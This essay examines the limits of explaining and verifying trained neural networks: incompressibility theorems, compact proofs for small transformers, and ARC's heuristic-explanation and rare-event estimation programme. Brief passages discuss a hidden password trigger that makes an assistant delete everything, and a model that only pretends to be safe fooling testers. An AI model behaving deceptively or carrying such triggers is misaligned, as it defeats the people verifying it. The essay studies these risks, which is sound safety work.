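- Apply the conclusion to the smallest system you can think of, preferably the author's own example.
- Find out what the verifier in the proof can see. A proof about a verifier that only runs tests says nothing about one that reads the weights.
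- Compare the theorem with the corollary, the abstract and the title, and look for conditions that have disappeared. Großmann, for example, uses the heading "Alignment is not solvable", but writes below it that narrow alignment problems "may be solvable under restricted conditions".
- Check whether the recommended remedy does what the paper has just declared impossible.

Pérez-Acle lists what the theorems don't show near the start of the paper, which is a good sign. The list says that the results don't make gatekeeping hopeless or give any probability of harm. Pérez-Acle also reports simulations with 2.2 million random programs to find out how often the problem arises, and concludes that it is typical of programs written to defeat the gatekeeper, not of programs in general.

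## Fifth check: must an explanation reproduce the whole network?

Unlike a lossless copy of a file, an explanation can leave out most details. How much incompressibility limits explanation therefore depends on how much of a network's behaviour the explanation has to reproduce.

### The argument from a complicated world

Lillicrap and Kording argued in 2019 that capable networks hold too much information to describe compactly. To perform as well as people, a network has to encode facts about the world, many of which can't be derived from general principles. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that red ones appear in a famous song. People know such facts about roughly 30,000 categories of object. A description that performs as well as the network has to contain these facts too, so it can't be short.

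In Go, another of their examples, each new rule keeps improving play, so any short list of rules leaves out a lot. They also reported that, as of 2019, nobody could readily compress an image-recognition network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people couldn't understand even the compressed networks.

Physicists can summarise a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording doubted this would work for complex tasks, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, whereas each brain cell may be unique. They recommended studying how networks learn instead. But they allowed that people might one day understand trained networks, since many things that once seemed impossible have since been done.

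Their argument is about descriptions that could perform the network's task. They accepted that a rough description might still predict a particular behaviour, such as eye movements.

### A simpler copy is wrong somewhere

Rao treats an explanation as a simpler function that imitates the model. Rao proves that if the explanation's Kolmogorov complexity is well below the model's, the two must give different outputs on at least one input.

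Suppose the model has a complexity of 1,000,000 bits and the explanation has 500,000. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function, so the explanation's 500,000-bit program would also compute the model. But the model's shortest program has 1,000,000 bits, so the two must disagree on at least one input.

The proof doesn't show how often the explanation and the network disagree, or whether the disagreement matters. Suppose the single-answer network picks "finished" for every request except one, a random-looking string of 1,000 characters, for which it picks "open calendar". An exact description has to include that string, which takes about 6,600 bits. The explanation "it always picks 'finished'" is far shorter, and wrong on one request in 10^2000. That error is harmless for most purposes, but it would matter a great deal if the exceptional command were "delete all files",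 because anyone who knew the string could use it to trigger the deletion.

The theorem also covers only explanations that imitate the model. The statement "this assistant never issues the deletion command" doesn't specify which command the assistant will pick for a given request. It isn't an explanation in Rao's sense, so it can be short, true and useful without contradicting the theorem.

Rao does try to show that errors can be frequent. For a function that gives a random yes or no to each *n*-bit input, Rao claims that any explanation slightly shorter than the full table of answers is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false, because a program that stores 60% of the answers and outputs "no" for the rest would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of all inputs. The proof's counting argument works only for explanations up to about 18% of the table's length.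 Within that range the result is true, but it concerns random answers, and trained networks are useful because their answers follow patterns.

### Explaining one decision or the usual inputs

Many explanations cover only a small part of a model's behaviour, such as why it refused one applicant a loan. Rao argues that these can be much shorter than an explanation of the whole model, assuming that the model is smooth, meaning that its output never changes by more than some constant *L* times the change in its input. For example, if *L* is 2 and an applicant scores 0.7, then all applicants within a distance of 0.01 score between 0.68 and 0.72. "Applicants like this score about 0.7" is then a short explanation that is accurate to within 0.02.

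For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the area into small regions with one constant score each, and asserts that a short program can return the right constant for every region. But the program must either store the constants, which may make it long, or run the original model to find them, which makes it no simpler than the model. The proof therefore works only where the output is nearly constant. The weaker claim that a local explanation never has to be longer than a global one of the same accuracy does hold in general, because the global one also works locally.

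Another of Rao's results concerns the inputs that occur in practice. Data with 1,000 measurements per case may vary in only about ten independent ways, because the measurements depend on one another. An explanation of a smooth model can then ignore combinations that never occur. Leaving constants aside, an explanation with an error tolerance of 0.1 would need at most about 10^10 regions, instead of 10^1000. Nobody could read a list of ten billion regions, but a model with a simple pattern may need far fewer.

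### What the theorem implies for regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. Regulators would have to restrict models to a complexity that people can follow, accept some error in the explanations, or stop requiring explanations that people can understand.

The proof relies on the worst-case error. If the model answers yes or no, one wrong prediction on one input gives the maximum error, so "negligible error" means no mistakes at all, which is much stricter than what most people mean by the phrase. If the output is a probability, two outputs can differ by as little as we like, so Rao's lower limit on the error is zero. Nothing in the formula for this limit grows with the model's complexity, so it doesn't support Rao's claim that the limit exceeds any negligible amount once a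 model is complex enough.

The result does mean that no one could comply with a law requiring an explanation of every model, however complex, that is both perfectly accurate and simple enough for a person to understand. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may contain this contradiction. But the article, as Rao quotes it, requires "sufficient transparency" for users to interpret a system's output, which doesn't require a perfect copy of the system.

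Rao's own proposal avoids the problem. A regulator would specify the purpose of an explanation, the inputs it must cover, and its permitted error and form. For example, a bank might have to explain its loan refusals with a list of rules that predicts at least 99% of them. Whether such a list exists depends on the bank's model, and the bank can test a proposed list on past applications.

### A lower limit on the length of a complete explanation

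Suzuki and Wang found that a limit based on Kolmogorov complexity alone is too weak, because a good AI can be easy to explain even when the ideal behaviour is highly complex. The same problem applies to Rao's theorem. Suppose the best possible answers to users' questions follow a simple pattern, except that one extremely complicated text is very slightly more likely than it would be under that pattern. An exact description of the ideal behaviour has to include the whole text, so its complexity can be as high as we like. But an AI that ignores the text and follows the pattern performs almost perfectly and has a short, complete explanation.

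They instead measure the complexity of individual answers. Their proof uses an explanation to compress an answer. From a completely faithful explanation, a computer can calculate how likely the AI is to give each possible answer. A standard coding method then gives likely answers short codes: an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gets about 10 bits. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct the answer, so their combined length can't be less than the answer's complexity. Leaving out small terms, the inequality is

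−log₂ Q(*y*|*x*) + |*e*| ≥ C(*y*|*x*)

where Q(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the AI gives answer *y* to question *x*, |*e*| is the length of the explanation in bits, and C(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*. Suppose the right answer has a complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI gives it with probability 2^−1000. The code takes 1,000 bits, so the explanation needs about 9,000. Averaged over questions, the inequality means that if the right answers are complex and the AI tends to give them, no complete explanation can be short.

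The inequality is correct, but it sets a low limit. In the example, 9,000 bits are only about 1,300 characters of plain English text. A program can always print an answer in full, so the answer's complexity is never much higher than its length, and the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answers themselves. If a chatbot's answers fill half a page, a complete explanation of half a page wouldn't violate it.

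We can get a much higher limit by applying the same reasoning to many questions at once. Suppose an assistant has learned the random six-digit membership numbers of a million people. Each number takes about 20 bits, so the answers together have a complexity of about 20 million bits. If the assistant gives every correct answer a probability close to 1, the codes take up hardly any space, and the explanation has to contain nearly all of the 20 million bits. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang use, 238 words per minute, the explanation would take about 43 hours to read. A complete explanation therefore has to include every independent fact the system has reliably learned, which is an exact version of Lillicrap and Kording's point about balloons.

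The weights are a complete explanation, but there are far too many to read. Suzuki and Wang calculate that someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. At that rate, reading a model with a billion 16-bit weights, small by 2026 standards, would take four years. They conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use. Their theorem applies only to completely faithful explanations, so it sets no limit on these partial ones.

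### How far real networks compress

Published language models compress by about a third. Many use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which works like scientific notation. One bit stores the sign, eight store the exponent, which gives the number's rough size, and seven store its digits. Most weights are of similar size, so a few exponents cover nearly all of them. In three models from 8 to 32 billion parameters, *ZipServ* (2026) found that the three most common exponents account for over 67% of the weights. The exponent therefore carries only about 2.6 bits of information, which reduces a weight from 16 bits to about 10.6. The signs and digits hardly compress. *NeuralZip* (2026) measured about 6.97 bits of information in the seven digit bits.

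Other measurements agree fairly well. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) describes a method that shrinks models to about 70% of their original size without changing any output. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression*, studied models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and found 11 to 12 bits of information per 16-bit weight. They also report up to tenfold savings, but for simple 4-bit formats, in which a few values cover most of the weights.

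We can learn almost nothing from these savings about what the networks have learned. *LCT* (2026) reports that random numbers from a bell curve compress to 10.46 bits each in the same format, which is about the same as trained weights. The compressors save space mainly because most weights are small, and they find little other pattern.

The weights may still contain a pattern that compressors can't find, as the digits of pi do. Tan and colleagues call their figures a minimum for any lossless method, but that holds only for methods that encode each weight separately and use nothing but how often each value occurs. *NeuralZip* also looked at exponents in groups of two or four. Grouping saved at most 0.43 bits per exponent, though exponents farther apart could still be related. The measurements give upper limits on the complexity of the weights, which could be far lower.

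### How much a network can memorise

A different kind of experiment gives a lower limit. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random strings. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so a model can improve only by memorising them. They calculated how much shorter the strings become if the encoder and decoder can both use the trained model. The saving stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the saving was about 25 million bits.

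Random strings almost certainly have no short description. If a model shortens their description by 25 million bits, describing the model must therefore take at least about 25 million bits. The stored weights take up about 110 million bits, so the file can't be compressed to less than about a quarter of its size. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so the limit applies to the function the model computes as well as to its weights. Chaitin's theorem rules out proving this for one particular network, but the chance of an exception is astronomically small.

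The figure varies by experiment. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits per parameter with random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter for small sets of extra weights added to an existing language model, but notes that the true capacity may be higher.

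These experiments all measure how much a network can memorise. A network trained on ordinary text may memorise less than that. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they reach capacity, then begin to learn general patterns instead and retain less about individual examples. Nobody knows how much of a commercial model's weights is incompressible, but a model that correctly answers millions of unrelated factual questions must hold millions of incompressible bits.

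### Describing a network by how it was made

Training sets another upper limit on the complexity of the weights. If engineers can repeat a training run exactly, then the training code, the data and the random seed (the number that determines all the random choices) together describe the final weights. The complexity therefore can't be much more than the combined length of these three.

For AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, this limit is very low. AlphaZero had no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses this example.

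The limit is useless for a language model because the training data is longer than the weights. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model that takes up about 32 gigabytes and was trained on text they put at around 7 terabytes. Even compressed to a third of its size, the text would be more than 70 times as long as the weights. Someone who already has the text needs only the code and the seed to reproduce the model, but most of the information in the model comes from the text.

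Lillicrap and Kording gave Go as an example of a domain that resists compact description. Yet AlphaZero's weights have a very short description, and people still can't follow how it chooses its moves. The obstacle in this case is the enormous amount of computation needed to get from that description to a particular move, not incompressibility.

The forum post *An Analogy for Interpretability* describes an even simpler case, a perfect chess player. Its program lists every possible game and works backwards from the final positions to find the best move in each earlier one. This takes one paragraph to explain, but no computer could finish the calculation. There are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three, and the numbers keep growing. Knowing the program wouldn't help an opponent understand why a particular move wins.

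The post also considers positions with several equally good moves. If the program always chooses the first in alphabetical order, the full table of its moves has low complexity. If it chooses at random, the table has very high complexity, because it contains all those random choices. But the program that chooses at random is no harder to understand than the one that chooses alphabetically.

### Structure and noise

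Kolmogorov complexity counts random details as well as meaningful structure. A record of coin tosses consists entirely of random details, yet according to ARC's post, the sentence "it's random" describes everything important about it.

Sophistication measures only the structure in a string. Its definition uses two-part descriptions of the string. The first part is a program that specifies a set of strings with that structure, and the second part picks out the string from the set. The whole description has to be about as short as possible, and the second part has to look random. Sophistication is the length of the shortest first part that meets these conditions.

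For a million coin tosses, the set is "all strings of a million bits". It takes one line to specify, so the sophistication is tiny, but picking out the right string takes a million bits. If every second bit is 0 and the others are coin tosses, the complexity falls to about 500,000 bits, and the set becomes "all million-bit strings in which every second bit is 0", which still takes only one line to specify. A million zeros also have low sophistication, because one short program describes them completely. Sophistication is high only for strings whose structure itself takes a long time to describe.

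The assistant with a million membership numbers has a complexity of at least 20 million bits. But a good explanation might be "it looks up the name in a list and returns the number next to it", followed by a description of how the lookup works. The numbers can be listed separately, so incompressible facts don't prevent a short account of how a network uses them.

Whether trained networks have low sophistication is an open question. Like complexity, sophistication is uncomputable and ignores how long programs take to run, so AlphaZero's sophistication is low simply because its training code is short. Versions with a time limit may be closer to what people mean by structure. ARC's researcher suggests describing AlphaZero by a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run, and calls these ideas still half-baked.

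Leaving out the noise can be dangerous. A password that makes an assistant delete everything may be a random string, so it would count as noise under sophistication. "It deletes everything if the request contains a certain password" is a short and valuable explanation that omits the password's characters, but a researcher can give it only after finding out that the password exists.

### Copying, predicting and establishing one property

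Incompressibility limits some aims of explanation much more than others. An engineer studying the office assistant might want to copy it, predict what it usually does, or show that it never deletes everything.

A perfect copy can't be shorter than the assistant's Kolmogorov complexity, whatever language or diagrams the engineer uses. If the assistant stores a million unrelated facts, no account short enough to read will reproduce all its answers.

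To predict the network's behaviour on typical requests, the engineer needs only the information that those requests depend on. If nine out of ten requests are about opening, renaming or printing files, a page of rules might predict most of the commands correctly. The explanation must also include users' membership numbers if most users ask for them. How short it can be therefore depends on the requests and on how much error the engineer can accept, and the best way to find out is to test explanations on real requests. Even an explanation that predicts the response to 99.9% of requests correctly may fail to predict a rare command that deletes everything.

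A single property can have a short proof however complex the network is. Storing another million membership numbers in the filtered assistant's network adds about 20 million bits to the network's complexity, but the proof that the assistant never issues the deletion command stays the same because it depends only on the filter.

Low complexity doesn't make a system's properties easy to prove, either. The Turing machine Antihydra has only six states, yet nobody has proved that it runs forever. The length of a system's shortest description is therefore a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove.

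Some properties do require a lot of information. To check that the assistant gives every member the right number, an engineer needs a list of the right numbers. A network might also avoid deletion only because billions of weights happen to balance out, and then there may be no short explanation. We can't determine from Rao's theorem or Suzuki and Wang's whether a particular network is like this.

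## What can be proved or estimated about a trained network

If a network behaves well for a simple reason, people who know that reason should be able to prove the good behaviour with much less work than trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using transformers small enough to check on every input.

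### Proving how accurate a small transformer is

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the transformers were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

All the networks use the same simple method. Attention determines how much each of the four numbers contributes to the output, and a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. The largest number therefore dominates, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

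A proof here consists of a calculation that turns the weights into a percentage and a mathematical argument that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation and compared 102 ways of constructing a proof.

The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A much shorter one needs only sequences with at most three different numbers. For the sequence 5, 12, 40, 20, it checks sequences such as 5, 5, 40, 20 and 12, 12, 40, 20, which have the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these, it must also be right on the original, because attention blends the contributions of the numbers. Even shorter proofs use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. They group many small numbers together and assume the worst case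 for the whole group.

| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of such sequences | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Groups, with a cruder way of adding up the network's parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. After that, the guarantee drops quickly, and the worst strategies guarantee practically nothing.

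Even a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows mistakes on almost 800,000 sequences. A similar guarantee for the single-answer network wouldn't show that it never picks "delete all files".

The results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. Proofs of the same length gave stronger guarantees for networks that fitted the simple description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations. A program takes a network's weights and an explanation, and uses the explanation to compute a guaranteed level of performance for the network.

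*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the method to compare two explanations of the same kind of network. In one task, the network receives two ways of rearranging five objects and has to give the result of doing one after the other. The verifier builds an idealised network that works exactly as the explanation describes, and calculates how far its score for the right answer exceeds its scores for the others. If the real network's scores never differ from the ideal ones by enough to close that gap, the real network is right too. For one example network, the first explanation led to a guarantee of 100% accuracy and the second to a guarantee of 0%. The first explanation produced useful guarantees for most of the trained networks.

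### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

Short proofs save work by bounding parts of the network separately. These bounds can be too loose because they ignore how the parts are related, as with the units *p* and *q* in the second check. The difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table comes from a trick that takes some of these relations into account.

It works only if somebody knows that the parts are related. Gross and colleagues also replaced several of the network's tables of weights with simpler approximations, which were good both individually and in combination. But the researchers knew of no reason why the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, so they had to assume in the proof that the errors did. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation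 of why random errors don't add up.

Adding layers can increase the error that a proof must allow for. If each layer can at most double an existing error, an error of 0.001 could grow to about 1 after ten layers. The proof must cover that case even if the errors stay tiny in practice.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports this problem in a language model with 33 million parameters. The aim was to automate the construction of compact proofs, which people had previously written by hand for each network and task. A crosscoder is a second network that describes the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of shared features. This description can in principle be turned into a proof by treating each unit as if only its strongest feature mattered and bounding the effect of the others. However, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total at a typical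 unit. Training the crosscoder differently raised this to 80%, but made the error in its description of the network 20% larger. The method gives useful bounds for some layers, but the bound for the whole model still guarantees nothing.

ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long term. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to bound every possible interaction between parts of the network, including those unrelated to the behaviour in question. Most of these unrelated interactions probably follow no pattern and do no harm, but a lack of pattern is hard to prove. ARC gives the example of π, whose digits look random. According to ARC, nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time. Chaitin's theorem is an extreme case, because it rules out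 proofs that a particular long string has no short description.

### Explanations that start from a guess

ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, a best guess made on the assumption that there is no structure beyond what has already been pointed out. The guess changes if more structure is found.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a small example, the formula "(*a* and *b*) and (*b* and *c*)". If each letter is independently true half the time, each bracket is true a quarter of the time. Treating the brackets as independent would give an estimate of 1/16 for the whole formula. Accounting for the *b* they share corrects this to 1/8, because the formula is true exactly when *a*, *b* and *c* are all true.

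Mathematicians have long reasoned like this. For example, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three prime factors, an odd number. If we treat whether each number has an even or odd number of prime factors as a coin toss, the totals for even and odd up to a billion should differ by only some tens of thousands. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that this difference grows hardly faster than the square root of the range. Mathematicians believed the hypothesis for this sort of reason long before Alpöge proved it with Claude in November 2026.

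ARC has also published a draft heuristic explanation of the networks that find the largest of several numbers. It roughly follows the second proof in the table, but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. Its estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees are, but unlike the guarantees, they can be too high.

#### Counting surprise

A proof's quality depends on its length and on how much it guarantees. ARC grades heuristic explanations by a single number, the total surprise, measured in bits. An event with probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise, so a fair coin landing heads carries one bit. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself, which comes from everything it includes that could have been otherwise, plus the surprise that remains once we accept it.

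ARC illustrates this with a logic circuit made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its eight inputs feed both a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two halves. The gates look random, yet the circuit seems to output "true" every time.

*With no explanation*, each of the 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs could have given "true" or "false". Getting "true" for all of them is as surprising as flipping 256 heads in a row, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

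*The last gate is an OR.* An OR gate with random inputs outputs "true" three quarters of the time. Specifying that the gate is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, so the total falls to about 107.25 bits.

*The NOT gates follow a pattern.* Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate, so the paired signals are opposites. Further along, either both have one or neither does. If the AND and OR gates are random, the correlation between paired signals shrinks by half with each layer, reaching −0.125 for the two signals that enter the last gate. That raises the chance of "true" from 0.75 to 0.78125. There are 15 pairs, so specifying the pattern takes 15 more bits. The total is 16 + 91.17 = 107.17 bits, which is barely an improvement.

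*The AND and OR gates follow a pattern too.* Wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Describing this pattern takes 7 bits for the seven pairs of gates. "Not (*a* and *b*)" means the same as "(not *a*) or (not *b*)", so swapping the gates and reversing the inputs makes the bottom half the negation of the top half. One of the two is always true, so the last OR gate always outputs "true". No surprise remains, and the total is 23 bits.

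The final explanation is also a proof. The second isn't, because an OR gate can output "false", but it still removes more than half of the surprise. The third step shows a practical difficulty, because someone searching by trial and error might discard the NOT pattern as nearly worthless, even though the solution depends on it.

The same accounting applies to memorised facts. If a network has stored a million random membership numbers, no explanation has a lower total surprise than a list of them, and ARC would accept the list as the explanation.

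### Does every coincidence have a reason?

This approach can work only if surprising behaviour has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, we would expect there to be an explanation.

In 2025 ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are logic circuits that never give the same output for two different inputs. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* considers circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits. Such a circuit has property P if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit and a string of advice, such that:

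- for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes V accept
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit would have property P only by an extreme coincidence. If *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs that end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand to do so. The chance that none would is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴, and for general *n* it is about e^(−2ⁿ). Some circuits have the property for a reason, which the advice could point out. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns final zeros into final ones.

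ARC first considered a simpler property, that a circuit always outputs 1. But V could check this without an explanation, by testing a few random inputs and accepting if they all gave 1. Testing doesn't work for property P, because a circuit might violate it on so few inputs that a random search would never find one.

#### The relation to NP = coNP

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack the property. If it had to reject all of them, the advice would amount to a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists think is false. NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input of a circuit gives a certain output, there is a short proof of this that is quick to check.

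Given any logic circuit C with *n* inputs, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged, except that it flips the last *n* bits whenever C outputs 0. An input ending in zeros then gives an output ending in zeros exactly when C outputs 1. The new circuit therefore has property P if and only if C never outputs 1, which is coNP-complete to decide.

V is allowed to accept some circuits that lack property P, which makes its task very different. Suppose a circuit leaves the first *n* bits alone and scrambles the other 2*n* at random. Only 2ⁿ cases are then relevant, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of violating P, so about 37% of these circuits have P by luck. V has to accept all of that 37%, and since only luck separates them from the other 63%, it will probably have to accept those too. This is permitted because such circuits are extremely rare among all reversible circuits.

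#### What it would mean if the conjecture were false

ARC writes that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction. It also notes that the conjecture could fail for an uninteresting reason, such as a flaw in the wording. No proof or refutation seems to have appeared. ARC thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved in standard set theory, because nobody can rule out that some circuit has the property by chance.

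A refutation would show that some circuits have property P without any short, checkable sign of it. It wouldn't show that training produces such circuits, so the third check's question would remain open. A proof wouldn't be enough for ARC's purposes either, because it would establish only that good advice exists, and finding that advice could be infeasible.

The conjecture bears on the worry that a network might avoid choosing the delete command only because billions of weights happen to balance out. If a network with a menu of 20 commands never picks one of them on any of 10^2000 requests, chance is not a credible explanation. By Gowers's principle, there is a reason, though it may be as long as the list of weights.

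### Estimating an average without sampling

ARC's current work focuses on estimating averages, such as how often a model causes a catastrophe. The usual method is to run the model on random inputs, but this is impractical for very rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. It would take about 10¹⁸ random tests to see one. If we know the conditions are independent, we can estimate each probability separately, with a few million tests in total, and multiply the results.

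The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure never has to do worse than sampling. ARC splits the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*. The task is to estimate the network's average output over all *x*, for a randomly chosen *c*. For every network architecture, there should be an estimator that works for all possible weights, if it also receives a suitable explanation that is at most a constant factor longer than the weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator has to meet these conditions:

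- It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
- Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs.
- It is "mechanistic".

The contexts are there to prevent cheating. With only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state the answer.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet. Roughly, ARC calls an estimator mechanistic if it never relies on unexamined cases being like examined ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, and nothing known about its structure suggests an average output above 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator would count only the 100 tested inputs and estimate 100 divided by the number of possible inputs. It may estimate 1 only if the explanation gives a reason why the network always outputs 1.

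The principle avoids the limits discussed in earlier sections because its accuracy requirement is weaker. An estimator that only has to be as accurate as sampling doesn't have to determine whether a single bad input exists, which is the problem that makes exact verification NP-hard. ARC also applies the principle to arbitrary programs, but stops each one after a million steps, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Incompressibility isn't an obstacle either, because only an algorithm has to be able to use the explanation, so it can be as long and as incomprehensible as the network.

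For rare events, however, a useful estimator has to be much more accurate than sampling. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero already gives a tiny squared error. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹², an estimate from a million samples has an expected squared error of about 10⁻¹⁸, while guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻²⁴, even though that guess provides no information. ARC expects estimators to do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee it.

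#### The result for random networks

In May 2026 ARC published its first full result of this kind, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They drew a network's weights at random, then estimated that particular network's average output over random inputs without running any inputs through it.

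The average output of a single unit is easy to calculate. If the unit outputs max(0, *z*) and its input *z* follows a standard normal distribution, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random samples would typically be off by about 0.06.

Later layers are harder because their inputs no longer follow an exact bell curve and are related to one another. Wu and colleagues describe these distributions with quantities called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order cumulants measure how much the signals vary and how they vary together, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the input and calculates approximate cumulants for each layer in turn, until it reaches the average output. Including higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

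For networks of a fixed depth, the best version provably needs about 1/*n* as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, where *n* is the number of units per layer. The proof covers units that compute polynomials, and requires *n* to be large and the permitted error to be small.

Their experiments used ordinary ReLU units, with up to 256 per layer. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 17 billion samples. At the full width, the best versions compared with sampling as follows:

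| Hidden layers | Result for the same amount of computation |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times smaller, and in some cases more than 100 |
| 8 | Worse than sampling when the algorithm includes fourth-order cumulants |

The method also estimated the probabilities of rare events well. In one test, the event was an output unit in a four-layer network receiving a value above 3. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. That many samples would almost certainly have missed such an event.

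Wu and colleagues count arithmetic operations rather than running time. Their current software spends most of its time on steps that account for few of the operations, but they expect better programming to fix this.

The most important restriction is that the theorem covers only networks with random weights, which do nothing useful, and not trained ones. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

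ARC concedes that good estimates for trained networks are difficult "even for tiny models". It is betting that researchers can first master random networks and then adapt the methods to each step of training. In 2026 it launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms, starting with networks of eight hidden layers. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the last round also used random networks, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, and closed on 17 October.

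### Objections to ARC's plan

ARC wants to go much further than random networks. It hopes to explain a model during training, use the explanation to estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

One objection is that much of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. It continues "Barack" with "Obama" because Barack Obama became president. Anyone explaining the weights has to accept this as a brute fact about the training data. But if brute facts are allowed, "the model behaves well whenever we test it" might count as one too, in which case a model that only pretends to be safe would pass.

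ARC replies that the data and the model should be treated differently, because training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised the world in this way. On this view, it is reasonable to use samples to learn how often people ask for help with homework, but not to infer that the model is safe. The distinction is principled, and "Obama follows Barack" is also a far simpler fact than "this model always behaves well". But ARC says it has spent very little time on the problem of real data, so the distinction remains untested.

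A second worry is that explaining everything could take unlimited effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search for the best explanation might waste time rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity, which the model doesn't use. The matching sampling principle partly addresses this by limiting the explanation's length and leaving unstructured details to the estimator. For example, if only ten bits of a circuit's input affect its output, the explanation has to specify which ten. ARC then lets the estimator try the 1,024 combinations of those bits.

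The step from random to trained networks is the hardest to defend, because nobody has shown how to find the structure that training creates and express it in a form an estimator can use. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights was trained. An ARC researcher wrote in 2026 that there was not "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and that continued failure on simple examples would be a major warning sign.

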